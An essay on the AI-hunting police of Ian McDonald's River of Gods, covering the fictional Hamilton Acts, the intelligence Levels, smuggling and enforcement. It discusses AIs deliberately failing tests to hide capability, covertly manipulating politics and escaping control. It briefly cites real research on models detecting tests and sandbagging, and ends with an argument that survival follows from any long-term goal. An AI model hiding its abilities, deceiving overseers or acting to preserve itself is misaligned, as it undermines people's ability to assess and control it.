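# The Krishna Cops: the police who hunt illegal AIs in Ian McDonald's River of Gods

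## The novel, its divided India and the law against advanced AI

*River of Gods* is a 2004 science fiction novel by the British writer Ian McDonald. It is set in August 2047, around the hundredth anniversary of Indian independence, in an India that has broken up into about a dozen states. Artificial intelligences, which McDonald calls "aeais", do much of the work there, but the law forbids the most capable ones. A police force called the Krishna Cops, after the Hindu god, finds and destroys them, and the official word for this is excommunication. McDonald was born in Manchester, had lived in Northern Ireland since he was five, and had been publishing fiction since 1982. The novel won the British Science Fiction Association's award and was shortlisted for the Hugo and the Arthur C. Clarke Award, according to the profile printed with his interview in the trade magazine Locus, *Ian McDonald*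 (2006).

McDonald told Locus that the book began at a lunch in 1999 with his agent, John Parker, and his editor, John Jarrold. They were discussing *Kim*, Rudyard Kipling's novel of British India, when McDonald asked why nobody had written a science-fiction equivalent. Jarrold answered that it was McDonald's job to write one. McDonald was soon saving web pages about the Bangalore software industry and about call centres that gave their Indian staff British names and showed them old British soap operas so that they could chat with customers on hold. He thought the future was heading this way, and a soap opera became an important part of his plot.

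He had a second model in John Brunner's *Stand on Zanzibar*, which had impressed him as a teenager because its future felt lived in. Brunner got that effect by mixing imitations of different media, and McDonald got it with a large cast. In SFFWorld's *Interview with Ian McDonald*, he said he wanted readers to see India as the blind men in the old Indian story perceive the elephant, each feeling a different part and imagining a different animal. A single narrator would have meant either long stretches of explanation or a flat world. The plot also needed a large cast because it centers on a conspiracy, and conspiracies succeed only if it is very hard for any one person to see the whole. The novel's Krishna Cop, Mr. Nandha, is one of ten main characters and knows only part of the conspiracy. His wife, a politician, a gangster, a journalist and a set designer on the soap opera are among those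 who know other parts, and McDonald says that several of his characters never see the bigger picture.

### A country short of water and full of AIs

The two new states that matter most here are Bharat, whose capital is Varanasi, the holy city on the Ganges, and Awadh, upstream, whose capital is Delhi. The novel's first chapter, which appears on Worlds Without End's *River of Gods* page, opens three years after the last monsoon. Awadh has dammed the river at Kunda Khadar, and the water at Varanasi is so low that the sight makes a gangster uneasy as he dumps a body in it. Hawkers sell water by the bottle, the cup and the sip. The ruling Rana family is building a new capital on what the narrator calls Asia's biggest building site. Shenoy (2016), in *What'll India look like in 2047?*, explains that Bengal responds to the drought by towing in ice from the Antarctic. McDonald told SFFWorld that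 Bharat's prime minister lets herself be drawn into a water war with her neighbour to save her career and to hold off a Hindu fundamentalist party.

AIs are part of ordinary life in the novel's divided India. In *The Little Goddess*, a companion story to the novel, a young woman's selling points at a Delhi marriage agency include her ability to manage household AIs and human staff. People wear a palmer, a glove computer with a hook behind the ear, and its AI answers their questions and reads them the news. Another AI watches the weather from high above the country. AIs also work as accountants, tax consultants, wedding planners and air traffic controllers, and children play with AI toys.

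The most visible AIs are the cast of *Town and Country*, a soap opera that grips both Bharat and Awadh, in which AIs play all the characters. They also play the actors who supposedly play those characters, because, as McDonald explained to SFFWorld, the gossip columns around a soap matter as much as the soap. Viewers knowingly follow the romances and quarrels of celebrities who have never existed. Their society has few qualms about machines that pass for people, which is one reason a ban on such machines has to come from outside.

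### The two companion stories

McDonald returned to this world in two shorter works, both first published in the American magazine *Asimov's Science Fiction*. "The Little Goddess" (2005) grew out of the Nepalese leg of his research trip, which he had considered an add-on. Its narrator is a Nepali girl whom Kathmandu worships as a living goddess until she first bleeds. She goes to Delhi to find a husband and ends up smuggling AIs for a dataraja, the local word for a person who owns and shelters them. "The Djinn's Wife" (July 2006) won the Hugo for best novelette, according to Worlds Without End's page on the story. In it, a Delhi dancer named Esha marries A. J. Rao, an AI who works as a diplomat and also has a part in *Town and Country*.

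Both stories show the coming war from the Awadhi side. According to a 2006 essay on the website of Vector, the British Science Fiction Association's journal, both end around the day Awadh signs the law against advanced AI, which makes Esha's husband a rogue and the former goddess a fugitive. The former goddess believes she was five in 2034. She leaves for Delhi just after her fourteenth birthday and spends almost two years there before her troubles start, so a rough guess for the signing is 2045 or 2046, shortly before the events of the novel.

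"The Little Goddess" is also McDonald's fullest account of the law, though it comes through two characters, neither of whom is an ideal witness. The girl admits at first that she does not know what the law is. Her employer Ashok, the dataraja, knows it well but stands to lose everything under it.

### The Hamilton Acts

The law is called the Hamilton Acts in both the novel and the story, and the United States wants other countries to adopt it. Irenees' *Happy Birthday, India!*, a review on a peace-studies website, uses the name for the law that limits the sentience of AIs and adds that a ministry excommunicates the rogue ones.

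Reviewers differ on what sort of law this is. Grant (2006), in *A journey into India's future*, calls it a United Nations decree. Yee (2006), in a review also titled *River of Gods*, writes that a treaty controls AIs. "Treaty" fits McDonald's text better. In "The Little Goddess", Awadh's government signs the Acts and its parliament then votes on ratifying them, as states do with treaties. The narrator also once calls them the Hamilton Accords. The United Nations plays no part in that story, though Grant was reviewing the novel and may have found the decree there.

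The American government's motive is also a little uncertain. According to Grant, it fears that AIs above a certain complexity will outstrip their makers and perhaps destroy humanity. Ashok describes a more religious motive, complaining that the Americans go on about "the mockery of a human soul" and regard his AIs as the spawn of Satan. He is mocking his opponents, so he may be exaggerating, but the two motives are compatible, and a real campaign for such a law would probably include both.

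Awadh ratifies the Acts in exchange for Favored Nation status, which means better terms of trade with the United States. When the girl first meets Ashok, he is sure that Awadh will never sign. He says that its economy is information technology, with more graduates in one district of Delhi than in the whole of California, and that the Americans need Awadhi AIs because nobody else is as good at quantum cryptography. The girl reads the opinion columns and comes to think, correctly, that Awadh will ratify the Acts to get the trade deal. On the day of the vote, parliament takes up the Acts at ten in the morning, and the prime minister and the American ambassador are due to announce the trade package at noon.

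By then Ashok has worked out why his side lost. He asks whether parliament is more likely to listen to a software entrepreneur or to a family whose dam will guarantee Awadh's water for fifty years. This is probably the dam at Kunda Khadar, in which case the people who are drying out Bharat also have more influence in Delhi than the AI industry does. Krishna Cops are patrolling the platforms at Delhi station well before the vote, and rumours spread through the city that they are going from house to house, that the government has outlawed children's AI toys and that American marines are on their way.

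Bharat faces the same American pressure and has much more to lose. Ashok says a quarter of its foreign-exchange earnings comes from licensing *Town and Country*, a programme generated entirely by AIs. Signing the Acts would shut down one of the country's largest exports. But Bharat does not want to antagonise the United States, especially with a hostile neighbour upstream, so it compromises. It bans AIs above a higher limit than the Americans want, requires a licence for the rest, and posts Krishna Cops at airports and railway stations. The narrator of McDonald's story compares the plan to "trying to hold back the Ganga with your fingers."

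Under the licensing system, an AI in Bharat can be illegal because it is too intelligent or because nobody has registered it. Describing Mr. Nandha's job to SFFWorld, McDonald said that the officer excommunicates "unlicensed" AIs, which covers both cases. Bharat's police therefore have a much wider remit than the phrase "a ban on superintelligence" would suggest, and it includes even quite modest programs if they are unregistered.

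### Levels, and where the line falls

The law needs a measure, and in these stories it is a number called the Level. Nobody in "The Little Goddess" explains how an engineer would arrive at one, but McDonald gives enough examples to show roughly how the scale runs:

- A Level 2.6 in Ashok's collection casts horoscopes. Ashok says that it is not very smart and knows about nothing else, and the narrator, who gets to know it from the inside, says that it is not sentient.
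- Ashok describes his stable in general as Level 2.75.
- A Level 2.8 can pass as human 99 percent of the time.
- A nervous young smuggler at Varanasi airport is carrying a couple of specialist 2.85s on his palmer.

The scale is evidently steep. The newspaper columnists the girl reads expect the Acts to outlaw every AI more intelligent than a langur monkey. If this is the same limit as the 2.5 that Ashok later hears about, then three tenths of a Level separate a monkey from a machine that almost anyone would take for a person. The horoscope program is hard to reconcile with this scale, since it ranks above the monkey but can do only one thing. Perhaps a Level measures skill within a field more than general intelligence, or perhaps McDonald wanted official-sounding numbers and did not worry much about what they measured.

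Accounts of the legal limit conflict, and some of the confusion comes from running two countries together.

| Limit | Where it applies | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Awadh | McDonald, through Ashok, as a rumour before the signing |
| 2.8 | Bharat | McDonald, through the narrator, as the policy in force |
| 2.8 | Awadh | Vector, summing up both companion stories |
| 3 | No state named | Shenoy, summing up the novel |

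Bharat's figure of 2.8 is the best supported. The narrator states it as fact, at a point when she says she knows the politics as well as Ashok does. For Awadh she has only his "Word is, everything above level 2.5", but Ashok's behaviour supports the rumour. He pays to have a 2.6 smuggled out of Delhi. If Awadh's limit had been 2.8, that program and his 2.75s would have been legal where they were, and he would have had little reason to take the risk.

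Vector's figure of 2.8 for Awadh may not be a mistake. The essay also says that an AI of this Level is indistinguishable from a human 95 percent of the time, while the figure in "The Little Goddess" is 99 percent. Since the essay covers both that story and "The Djinn's Wife", its two figures may come from the latter, in which case McDonald changed his numbers from one story to the next. Awadh may also have finally signed at a different limit from the one Ashok had heard about.

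The figure of 3 is the weakest. Shenoy writes that the law stops AIs from rising above Level 3, where they could pass the Turing test by convincing a human judge that they are human. But in the novel, a 2.8 already passes as human almost every time. Shenoy may have been thinking of the novel's phrase "Generation Three".

The legal limit is 2.5 in Awadh and 2.8 in Bharat, so an AI between the two is illegal in Delhi but can be licensed in Varanasi, a train ride away. Most of what Ashok owns seems to fall in that range. The young man at the airport has 2.85s, which are illegal at both ends of his journey.

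Generation Three AIs are far above all of these. Mark Teppo, reviewing the novel for the magazine Strange Horizons, puts them at more than twenty thousand times the human baseline. He is measuring what he calls an "existential framework", which has no obvious unit, so the number is best read as an indication of scale. He also says they differ from humans in kind, because a human being perceives the world from one point, whereas a Generation Three AI consists of legions of nodes that act together across the global network. Their existence is the central secret of the plot. According to Vector, they take refuge in the data-havens of Bharat, the stores where datarajas keep AIs out of the reach of foreign law. Bharat's own limit outlaws them too, so they probably didn't go there for legal protection. More likely, they went because Bharat, for the sake of its soap opera, keeps AIs running that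 are more advanced than its neighbour allows, and a Generation Three AI is harder to notice among them.

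## How the Krishna Cops find and destroy an illegal AI

### Mr. Nandha and his avatars

The novel shows the police mainly through one officer, Mr. Nandha, who works in Varanasi. Vector's essay calls him strait-laced, and reviewers tend to keep the "Mr." when they write about him. Mark Teppo writes in Strange Horizons that Nandha concentrates harder on his duties as problems develop in his personal life, and that his main duty by then is pursuing a Generation Three AI.

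Mr. Nandha hunts AIs with other AIs, called avatars. Shenoy names four of them, Ganesha, Kali, Indra and Saraswati, and writes that they are more powerful than the AIs they help him catch. Grant describes Mr. Nandha's equipment as software that incapacitates or destroys a rogue AI, which suggests that he can disable one without destroying it. Teppo places the avatars inside a weapon called the god gun, which can bring down both people and machines. These accounts are compatible if the gun is some kind of firearm that also delivers hostile software.

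Shenoy does not explain which avatar does what, but the names are probably a good guide, because McDonald matched names to jobs in "The Little Goddess". On her last trip, the former goddess who narrates that story smuggles five AIs, and each has a name from Hindu tradition that suits its work:

| AI | Its work in the story | The figure in Hindu tradition |
|---|---|---|
| Nasatya | Medicine | One of the twin physicians of the gods |
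| Vaishvanara | Nutrition | The fire that digests food |
| Maya | Architectural models | The architect of the demons |
| Brihaspati | Biochip design | The teacher of the gods |
| Tvastri | Engineering | The craftsman of the gods |

On the same pattern, Ganesha, the remover of obstacles, would get Mr. Nandha past an AI's defences, and Saraswati, the goddess of learning, would search and analyse. Indra, who wields the thunderbolt, and Kali, who slays demons, would then do the killing. The gun might well need two avatars for killing because it has to work on both people and programs, but how they divide the work is a guess.

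The gun is probably standard issue, since the Awadhi Krishna Cops who patrol Delhi station in "The Little Goddess" also carry guns that can kill both humans and AIs. They need such a weapon because an illegal AI nearly always has a person close by. Ashok, the dataraja who employs the narrator, tells her that Krishna Cops hunt AIs, the people who house them and the people who carry them, and that they are "not picky". He also promises that they will never catch her, but this is less reliable than his warning because he is recruiting her as a carrier.

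### Airport and station

An AI small enough to fit on a palmer is hard to find in a city of millions. A person carrying one has to pass through a station, an airport or a border post, so the Krishna Cops concentrate on those places.

At Varanasi airport, the Krishna Cops identify the young smuggler with the two 2.85s by looking at him. The narrator has already noticed him two rows in front of her on the flight from Delhi, because he kept checking his breast pocket. She can't imagine how he got through security there. The Krishna Cops close in while the passengers queue at passport control. He runs across the marble arrivals hall towards the glass doors, and they shout and draw their weapons. The narrator keeps her head down. Although she has AIs in her head, an immigration officer checks her papers, sees one more young woman in search of a husband, and lets her through before the hall behind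 her goes silent.

McDonald doesn't describe a shot or a body. The silence most naturally means that the police have killed the courier, but they may have stopped him at gunpoint. Either way, the officers have caught the courier, who looked guilty, but missed the less suspicious-looking passenger.

The operation at Varanasi station is more thorough and does not depend on anybody looking nervous. The narrator arrives on the night train with her five AIs on the morning when Awadh's parliament votes on the Hamilton Acts. Krishna Cops line the exit ramps and check every passenger with palmers, waving their right hands over people "like blessings". Uniformed police stand behind them, with robots behind the police. The smugglers in the crowd drift towards the back, where armed police and riot-control robots have closed off the other end of the platform.

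The police's palmers might not have detected the protein chips in the narrator's skull, which Ashok had told her show up only on the highest-resolution scans. But she is sure the palmers can see through her scalp, and she does not wait to be scanned. Brihaspati, the chip designer, shows her what the police would do to the circuits in her head, and she imagines knives slicing slivers from her brain. Maya has an old architectural model of the station that includes a drain under the platform, with a hatch behind the tea stall. The narrator escapes by crawling through the sewage.

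After finding an AI, the police must establish that it is illegal. No officer in the story measures an AI's Level. In Bharat an officer would seldom need to, since a missing licence is enough. Awadh's rule, as Ashok understands it, depends on the Level alone, so the police there would need some kind of test, but McDonald does not describe one.

### The raid on the flower-sellers' street

Later that day, the narrator goes to meet Ashok's Varanasi agent, a woman slightly older than she is who removes the AIs from her head after each trip. The meeting place is a street where children thread marigolds into garlands. The scene there is the story's most detailed account of a case, and it shows how the Krishna Cops work once they know who they are looking for.

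The Krishna Cops know who their suspect is before they arrive. A policeman in full combat armour blocks the narrator's taxi, and through Brihaspati she can read the data on his visor, including deployments, communications and an arrest warrant. McDonald does not reveal how the police got the agent's address. The television news later presents the Varanasi arrests as a gesture of friendship between Bharat and Awadh, so the information may well have come from Delhi, where the police arrest Ashok at about the same time.

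A Krishna Cop in plain clothes leads uniformed officers through the door with guns drawn. The agent bursts from the balcony above them and grabs a washing line, which snaps and swings her down through the racks of garlands into the street. She sees the police and runs. An armoured policeman starts after her, but a robot leaps from a rooftop, overtakes her in two strides and cuts off her head.

In Varanasi, a robot beheads the agent as she runs away, although the warrant was for an arrest, she has no visible weapon, and nobody in the scene orders the robot to kill her. McDonald prepares the reader for this much earlier in the story, when one of the King of Nepal's robots beheads a young man in a festival crowd in Kathmandu. That killing probably saved many lives, because the man was about to blow himself up beside the child goddess.

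The narrator watches the rest on a television at a tea stall. According to the news, Delhi police have broken up a notorious smuggling ring. The footage cuts away before the robot strikes, and the last shot shows officers pushing Ashok, in plastic handcuffs, into a car. Ashok, who owned the AIs, is in custody, and his employee is dead.

Some readers have compared the Krishna Cops to the "encounter specialists" of the real Indian police, officers known for killing suspects in shoot-outs that critics say are often staged. The comparison fits the scene in the flower street fairly well, since the police kill a suspect there and the public sees only arrests. But the suspect dies in front of a large crowd, and the police don't try to stage a fight.

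The five AIs that the agent was due to collect escape in the narrator's head when she slips out of the taxi, and she takes them to Nepal, pursued by what she calls "hunter aeais". The police may have found others in the agent's house, left over from earlier deliveries, but McDonald never shows anyone destroying an AI in the story. The only description of the method is Ashok's remark that he won't wait for Krishna Cops to land in his garden with their "excommunication ware". This sounds like software that the officers bring with them, which agrees with what Grant writes about Mr. Nandha. The narrator expects surgery for an AI on chips inside somebody's skull.

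### Excommunication, Krishna and dharma

McDonald used the words "Krishna Cop" and "excommunicate" in his SFFWorld interview without explaining either.

Excommunication is primarily a Christian term. A church that excommunicates believers bars them from its sacraments, but they can usually repent and return, while an AI excommunicated by the Krishna Cops cannot. The word is therefore a euphemism, much like "retirement" in the film *Blade Runner*, where special police officers "retire" artificial humans by shooting them. Shenoy calls the Krishna Cops "Bladerunner-style" police. The word may also be a pun, because a program that lives on a network dies when someone cuts off its communications.

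The word "excommunication" also suits the law's American sponsors, if Ashok is right that they regard advanced AIs as a mockery of the human soul. But it's an odd choice for them. A church can excommunicate only its own members, so the official term partly implies that the AI was once part of the community.

Krishna is an earthly form of the god Vishnu. In the *Bhagavad Gita*, he says that he appears whenever dharma, meaning right order or duty, declines, to protect the good and destroy the wicked. He says this to Arjuna, a warrior who does not want to fight because he has relatives on the other side, and persuades him that fighting is his duty. The name flatters a police force that kills on behalf of public order, and it suits Mr. Nandha, who puts duty first.

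An early synopsis from the publisher, which the bookseller Blackwell's reproduces, supports this reading. It lists "Dharma-cops" among the characters and connects them with the government and artificial intelligence. Publishers often write such copy before a book is finished, so McDonald may have dropped the name, or a copywriter may have made it up. Whoever chose it was thinking of the police as guardians of dharma, the role Krishna claims in the *Gita*.

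Teppo finds it ironic that Mr. Nandha, who works more closely with gods than any other character, sees the Generation Three AI purely as a threat and never as something sacred. Teppo calls him the non-believer of the book.

### Gods as police equipment

McDonald, who is Northern Irish, gives an Indian policeman a gun themed around Hindu gods. Some readers object to this as exoticism, the use of another people's culture as decoration.

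McDonald's account of the book's origins gives his critics some evidence. He told SFFWorld that he wanted to make a stronger and "funkier" cyberpunk, the kind of science fiction that sets high technology among criminals and the poor, and that British Asian culture had just become fashionable in Britain. Praise from Western readers can also sound a little like the critics' objection. An enthusiastic review titled *RIVER OF GODS, by Ian McDonald* admires how easily he conjures up ways of thinking unlike "our own Western ways". A reader's review on Worlds Without End complains more specifically that technology affects India in the novel but India never shapes technology, citing the American combat robots that work as police and debt collectors.

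McDonald answered a broader version of the charge in the same interview. He had come across a long online argument about who this Westerner thought he was to write about another culture, and he complained that the people making it had not read the book. He said he could reply that he was the one living in the British Empire's last colony, meaning Northern Ireland, but that this "doesn't fit the script". He called the objection standard Western liberal guilt but admitted that it had made him think about what he writes. He also said he did not want to discourage Indian science fiction writers. The general verdict he had heard from Indian readers was "not bad for a firangi", or foreigner. Shenoy, who is Indian, is warmer and writes that McDonald has done his research.

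This defends McDonald's right to write about India but barely addresses the gods in the gun. The academic defence also concerns his general approach. In *Crossing the Border* (*Science Fiction Studies*, 2016), Suparno Banerjee argues that McDonald's Indian books depart from the Orientalism of mainstream Western science fiction, which treats Asia as strange and inferior. Banerjee concedes that McDonald's approach has flaws, but considers its empathy well suited to fiction that crosses cultural borders. He thinks an author needs to understand the culture deeply, and warns that relying too heavily on "native informants", insiders who explain their culture to outsiders, can create false expectations.

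The objection looks fairly weak where the gods are concerned, because India's government does name weapons this way. Its main ballistic missile is called Agni, after the god of fire, and it has developed a short-range anti-aircraft missile called Trishul, after Shiva's trident. A future Indian police force that called its software Kali would be following the same practice. In "The Little Goddess", the smuggled AIs have divine names too, and the narrator, who spent seven years as a goddess, treats them as companions.

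The complaint about technology is harder to dismiss as it applies to the police, because the law they enforce and the robots the reviewer describes are both American in origin. But McDonald's India also makes advanced technology of its own, and both Awadh and Bharat export AIs.

### Hunting AIs with AIs

The Krishna Cops depend on AI at nearly every stage of their work. They scan passengers with palmers, which are probably AIs, since the woman who gives the narrator her first palmer says that it is one. She also says that the flying machines over Kathmandu are clever enough to fly and hunt "and not much else", and the police robots in Varanasi are probably similar. Hunter AIs follow the fugitives, and Mr. Nandha has his avatars. Spotting the nervous courier at the airport seems to be the only success in the story that the police owe to human skill alone.

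All of this may be legal. The ban covers AIs above a certain Level, and a simple program that runs a robot is presumably well below it. The avatars are less clearly legal. If they are more powerful than the AIs they catch, as Shenoy writes, and some of those AIs exceed Bharat's limit of 2.8, then the avatars should exceed it too. The government may have exempted its own police, in which case the law mainly restricts who may own dangerous AIs and does not rid Bharat of them. Alternatively, the avatars may be powerful only in one kind of fight and within the limit overall.

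"The Little Goddess" suggests that both sides use the same sort of AI. Its narrator calls the AIs in her head her demons, and reflects that in Hinduism demons are only mirrors of the gods and that the winners write the history. Both she and the police have AIs named after gods, but hers are contraband because of a vote in parliament.

Specialised hunting software may be enough to beat a Level 2.85 AI on a smuggler's palmer, but a Generation Three AI is spread across the whole global network, and Bharat's law limits avatars to Level 2.8. To fight a Generation Three AI on equal terms, the police would need one of their own.

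## How AIs and their owners get round the ban

### Failing the test on purpose

The Krishna Cops can enforce a limit on intelligence only if somebody can measure it, and an intelligent AI has good reason to hide how intelligent it is. In the novel, the most popular actor in *Town and Country*, itself an AI, tells the Swedish-Afghan journalist Najia Askarzadah in an interview that any AI that could pass a Turing test is "smart enough to know to fail it" (quoted in Shenoy).

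The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine without knowing which is which, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell them apart. Turing assumed the machine would try to pass. Under the Hamilton Acts, the police destroy a machine that passes, so an AI has a reason to fail on purpose.

The Levels seem to rest on a test of this kind, in which a 2.8 passes as human 99 percent of the time. Gary Whitehouse writes in Green Man Review's *Ian McDonald's River of Gods* that the United States bans everything above Level 2.5, where an AI seems human 75 percent of the time. If these percentages define the scale, a 2.8 could test below the American limit by giving itself away in a little over a quarter of its conversations, perhaps by missing a few jokes.

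Playing dumb is less useful to an AI that is sold for its intelligence. Ashok, the Delhi dataraja, boasts that the Americans need his 2.8s, and he couldn't sell them if they hid their abilities. An inspector who doubted a test result could also ask the customers. Behavioural tests should therefore work fairly well on commercial products, but they work badly on the AIs the law's sponsors fear most, which have plans of their own and don't need anyone to notice how clever they are.

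Shenoy writes that Najia misses the importance of the remark. The remark is close to a confession, because the actor turns out to be part of a Generation Three AI.

People who test real AI now face a version of the problem McDonald described. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found that advanced models can sometimes tell a test from ordinary use and behave differently when they can, and that some will deliberately underperform when a high score would count against them. Researchers set up many of these cases to provoke the behaviour, and the cases don't show that any model is hiding a grand plan.

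### The illegal horoscope program

The Level 2.6 horoscope program that Ashok smuggles out of Delhi shows the opposite error. When the narrator of "The Little Goddess" first senses it in her head, she asks who it is. It can't answer, but it takes her out into the garden and shows her the planets as characters with loves and hatreds. Ashok says it thinks it lives out there, "like some kind of space monkey." If Ashok is right about Awadh's limit, the Krishna Cops there may destroy this program, while in Bharat its owner would only need a licence.

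A behavioural test may explain how such a limited program got such a high rank. People who consult an astrologer expect stock phrases and ask about little besides their horoscopes, so a program that knows nothing else could pass as human for a whole consultation. Something similar happened in the 1960s with ELIZA, a very simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, mainly by turning people's statements into questions. Some users felt that it understood them.

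Most of the narrator's other cargo is nearly as harmless. It includes accountants, counsellors, a fabric weaver, a wedding planner and an editor for the soap opera. But it also includes machine-soldiers, so the police have reason to worry about what crosses the border.

A low limit makes the ban harder to enforce, though a supporter could reasonably argue that any workable limit has to be crude. Officials can't study every program in Delhi, and losing some harmless horoscopes might be worth it to stop something dangerous. But when a government bans programs that do accounts or plan weddings, it gives ordinary businesses a reason to smuggle. On the morning of Awadh's vote, it seems to the narrator that every second passenger leaving her train is a smuggler. The police have to search them all, and the crowd of petty smugglers makes it easier for anyone carrying something worse to get through.

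### Ashok's smuggling operation

Ashok moves his AIs into the former goddess. He chooses her because years of being treated as divine have left her with a dissociative disorder, a split between herself and an "other". He believes nobody else could endure a second mind in their head.

The surgery takes place on a converted gas carrier moored off Kerala, outside territorial waters and out of reach of the patrol boats. Two men open the smuggler's skull and send in robots, smaller than the tiniest spider, that build processors out of protein. Most of the ship's secret surgery is for "the Western military", so she is evading an American-sponsored law through a business that Western armies pay for. She then spends six weeks in a bungalow by the sea while hormone treatment makes her hair grow back faster.

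On a normal run, Ashok touches his gloved finger to her forehead in Delhi and loads an AI. She takes the high-speed train to Varanasi in the women's carriage. At the Jantar Mantar, an old observatory full of giant sundials, Ashok's agent touches her forehead, removes the AI and hands her a roll of rupees. She makes the journey many times in one season. After she sees Krishna Cops on the platforms at Delhi, Ashok varies the transport, and she travels by plane, overnight country bus and chauffeured cars that queue among the trucks at the border.

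Her cover story is good because it was true until recently. Men outnumber women four to one in Delhi, and officials are used to young women crossing the border to look for husbands.

McDonald never explains why Ashok doesn't send his AIs over the network. The two governments may watch the connections between them, or a large AI may be hard to transmit unnoticed. McDonald may also have wanted a courier because a story needs a person in danger.

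On the last run Ashok loads five AIs at once. By then his bungalow is half empty, with only the processor cores left under dustsheets. The narrator says the Krishna Cops are welcome to them. In a raid, the police would find the hardware but none of the AIs that had made it illegal.

After the narrator escapes through the station drain and the agent is killed, she empties Ashok's bank account. She assumes that the hunter AIs are covering Varanasi's airport, railway and bus stations, so she leaves in an unlicensed taxi and catches a bus outside Jaunpur. A second bus takes her to Nautanwa, a border town she chose because it is small and out of the way. The emigration officer waves her through without looking at her identity card, and she walks into Nepal.

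On the road to Kathmandu, she uses the medical and nutritional AIs to work out that a screaming baby has coeliac disease, and the engineering one to disconnect a seized alternator before it can set the bus on fire. She decides to settle in the mountains and make her living by mending machines and healing people. No Krishna Cop appears in the Nepali scenes, and McDonald doesn't say whether Nepal has signed the Acts.

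The Krishna Cops in this story are much better at catching people than software. They arrest the owner, kill his agent and close the route, which they could fairly call a success, but all five AIs from the last run get away, and Ashok's earlier deliveries may have been sold on long before.

### Governments that enforce the ban for the money

Awadh signs the Acts for a trade deal, and Bharat holds out for the sake of *Town and Country*. Neither government seems to act mainly out of fear of AIs. According to Green Man Review, the United States also threatens trade sanctions against countries that don't adopt similar limits. A government that enforces a law to please a trading partner gains more from televised arrests than from a thorough search of its own companies.

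The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *McDonald, Ian* goes further and describes the limits as the work of a conservative America trying vainly "to defend its old prerogatives", which would make the ban largely a way for a declining power to hold back its competitors. This reading is only half persuasive. The Americans do have a commercial interest, as Ashok says, but the fear behind the law is well founded, because Generation Three AIs exist in the novel and are secretly manipulating people.

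A thorough search would in any case burden Bharat's businesses, because the state would have to let the police into the systems they run on. Readers who reviewed the novel on the catalogue site LibraryCat describe AIs that run heating and cooling systems, drive cars and work inside medical devices. The rogue ones hide in company networks and in "sundarbans", illegal software workshops that share their name with the mangrove swamps of Bengal.

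### What the Generation Three AIs do unseen

The largest hiding place is the soap opera *Town and Country*. Vector reveals that the show and all its players are part of one superintelligent AI, which uses them to understand how people turn their lives into stories. It uses Aj, a girl who can control machines and seems to know strangers' lives, for the same purpose. Because the show is part of the AI, the government can't look too closely at the most dangerous AI in the country without risking a quarter of the country's foreign earnings.

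The AI's curiosity appears to be real. Late in the book, Najia concludes that the AI, "a djinn made of stories", showed her the childhood she had suppressed because it wanted something it could believe it had not made up. Teppo quotes the passage in Strange Horizons.

The soap's cast may also have influence outside television. If every cast member is part of the larger mind, then so is A. J. Rao, the diplomat in "The Djinn's Wife", and part of that mind was working in diplomacy shortly before the war between Awadh and Bharat. Vector leaves open how far anyone stage-managed Rao's marriage.

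McDonald explained the design of his AIs in an interview with Lightspeed magazine from about early 2012. He was unconvinced by the idea of AI as a miniature human being, "a brain in a box", because human intelligence is a response to human bodies and surroundings. Hinduism gave him another model, in which small gods combine into bigger ones. A huge AI might likewise consist of thousands of smaller ones, none fully aware of being part of something larger. Irenees notes that the main AI in the novel calls itself Brahman, which in Hindu philosophy is the single reality behind all the gods.

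This design defeats the licensing system almost by accident, because officials assess one program at a time. Each actor in the soap could be below Level 2.8, take its test honestly and have a valid licence, while the cast as a whole was far above any limit.

In the same interview, McDonald made one of his few remarks about real AI. He said that what computer intelligence existed at the time could move only if people carried it around in a laptop or if it copied itself to another machine, and then it could make endless copies. The two methods correspond roughly to Ashok's courier and to the Generation Three AIs. Real AI doesn't come up in his interview with Cory de la Guardia from around 2019, *Sci-Fi Writer Ian McDonald Talks to CyberPunks.com*.

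The rest of the AIs' plan involves a politician, an investment firm and a power company. Reviewers mostly avoid giving it away, so parts of it have to be inferred.

The politician is N. K. Jivanjee, the Hindu fundamentalist leader who feeds Najia damaging information about Bharat's government. The scandal ends in the prime minister's assassination and the government's fall. One reader on LibraryCat asks who is manipulating all the characters and suggests Jivanjee or a mysterious company called Odeco. Jivanjee is very probably another character played by the AI behind the soap, since he works through Najia, the journalist that AI is studying. The public already follows the private lives of actors who don't exist, so it could easily follow an invented politician. It is less clear what the AI would gain from bringing down the government, though a country in chaos has less time to hunt for AIs.

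Odeco is a secretive investment firm that helped to build a particle collider for Ray Power, Bharat's great energy company. Vishram Ray, a failing stand-up comedian, inherits Ray Power's research arm and must decide whether to continue the project. Anders Monsen, reviewing the novel in 2007 for Prometheus, the newsletter of the Libertarian Futurist Society, writes that Vishram "seals a bargain with a cybergod, or cyberdevil". Since Odeco backs the project, it is probably the AI's front. A company is a convenient disguise for an AI because it can own money and sign contracts without anyone meeting the investor behind it or checking that the investor is human.

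The collider is meant to harvest zero-point energy, the energy a physical system keeps even in its lowest possible state. Physicists don't expect to extract it, because the system has no lower state to drop to. Ray Power's answer is to tap other universes, presumably ones whose lowest state has more energy than ours, so that energy would flow from there to here.

The project is a way out for the AIs. Monsen writes that the ending frees them from their dependence on electricity, the same solution Justina Robson uses in her novel *Silver Screen*. He doesn't say where they go, but another universe is the obvious destination, since they have just paid for a machine that can reach one.

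The novel's other mystery supports this. American astronauts have found an asteroid with a sphere inside it, which Shenoy identifies as an AI construct. The sphere holds images of four living people, including Aj and Mr. Nandha. Shenoy says it is older than the known universe, while a reader on LibraryCat says the asteroid is seven billion years old. Either age is greater than the Earth's, so whoever made the sphere knew of these people billions of years before they were born. The simplest explanation is that the AIs built it after they left, in a universe whose time doesn't match ours, and sent it back. At least one of the AIs may have had a different fate, since the same reader complains that McDonald leaves unclear what happens to one of his gods.

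Monsen finds the AIs' motives disappointing. He thinks McDonald keeps insisting they are not human and then has them behave like people, or like gods that people invented. Wanting to escape the police is a very human motive. But an AI with almost any long-term goal would need to survive to pursue it, so this part of their behaviour is easier to defend than Monsen allows.

### Would a better ban have worked?

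McDonald's plot is a strong argument against this particular ban and a weaker one against bans in general. A novel can't prove much about either, and the plot of a conspiracy thriller depends on the police not catching the conspirators early.

Several of the ban's failures come from uneven adoption. If Bharat had shared Awadh's limit, Ashok would have had no legal market in Varanasi. The story also offers some evidence that bans work where governments enforce them. The Generation Three AIs take refuge in Bharat, which they would hardly need to do if they could live as easily elsewhere.

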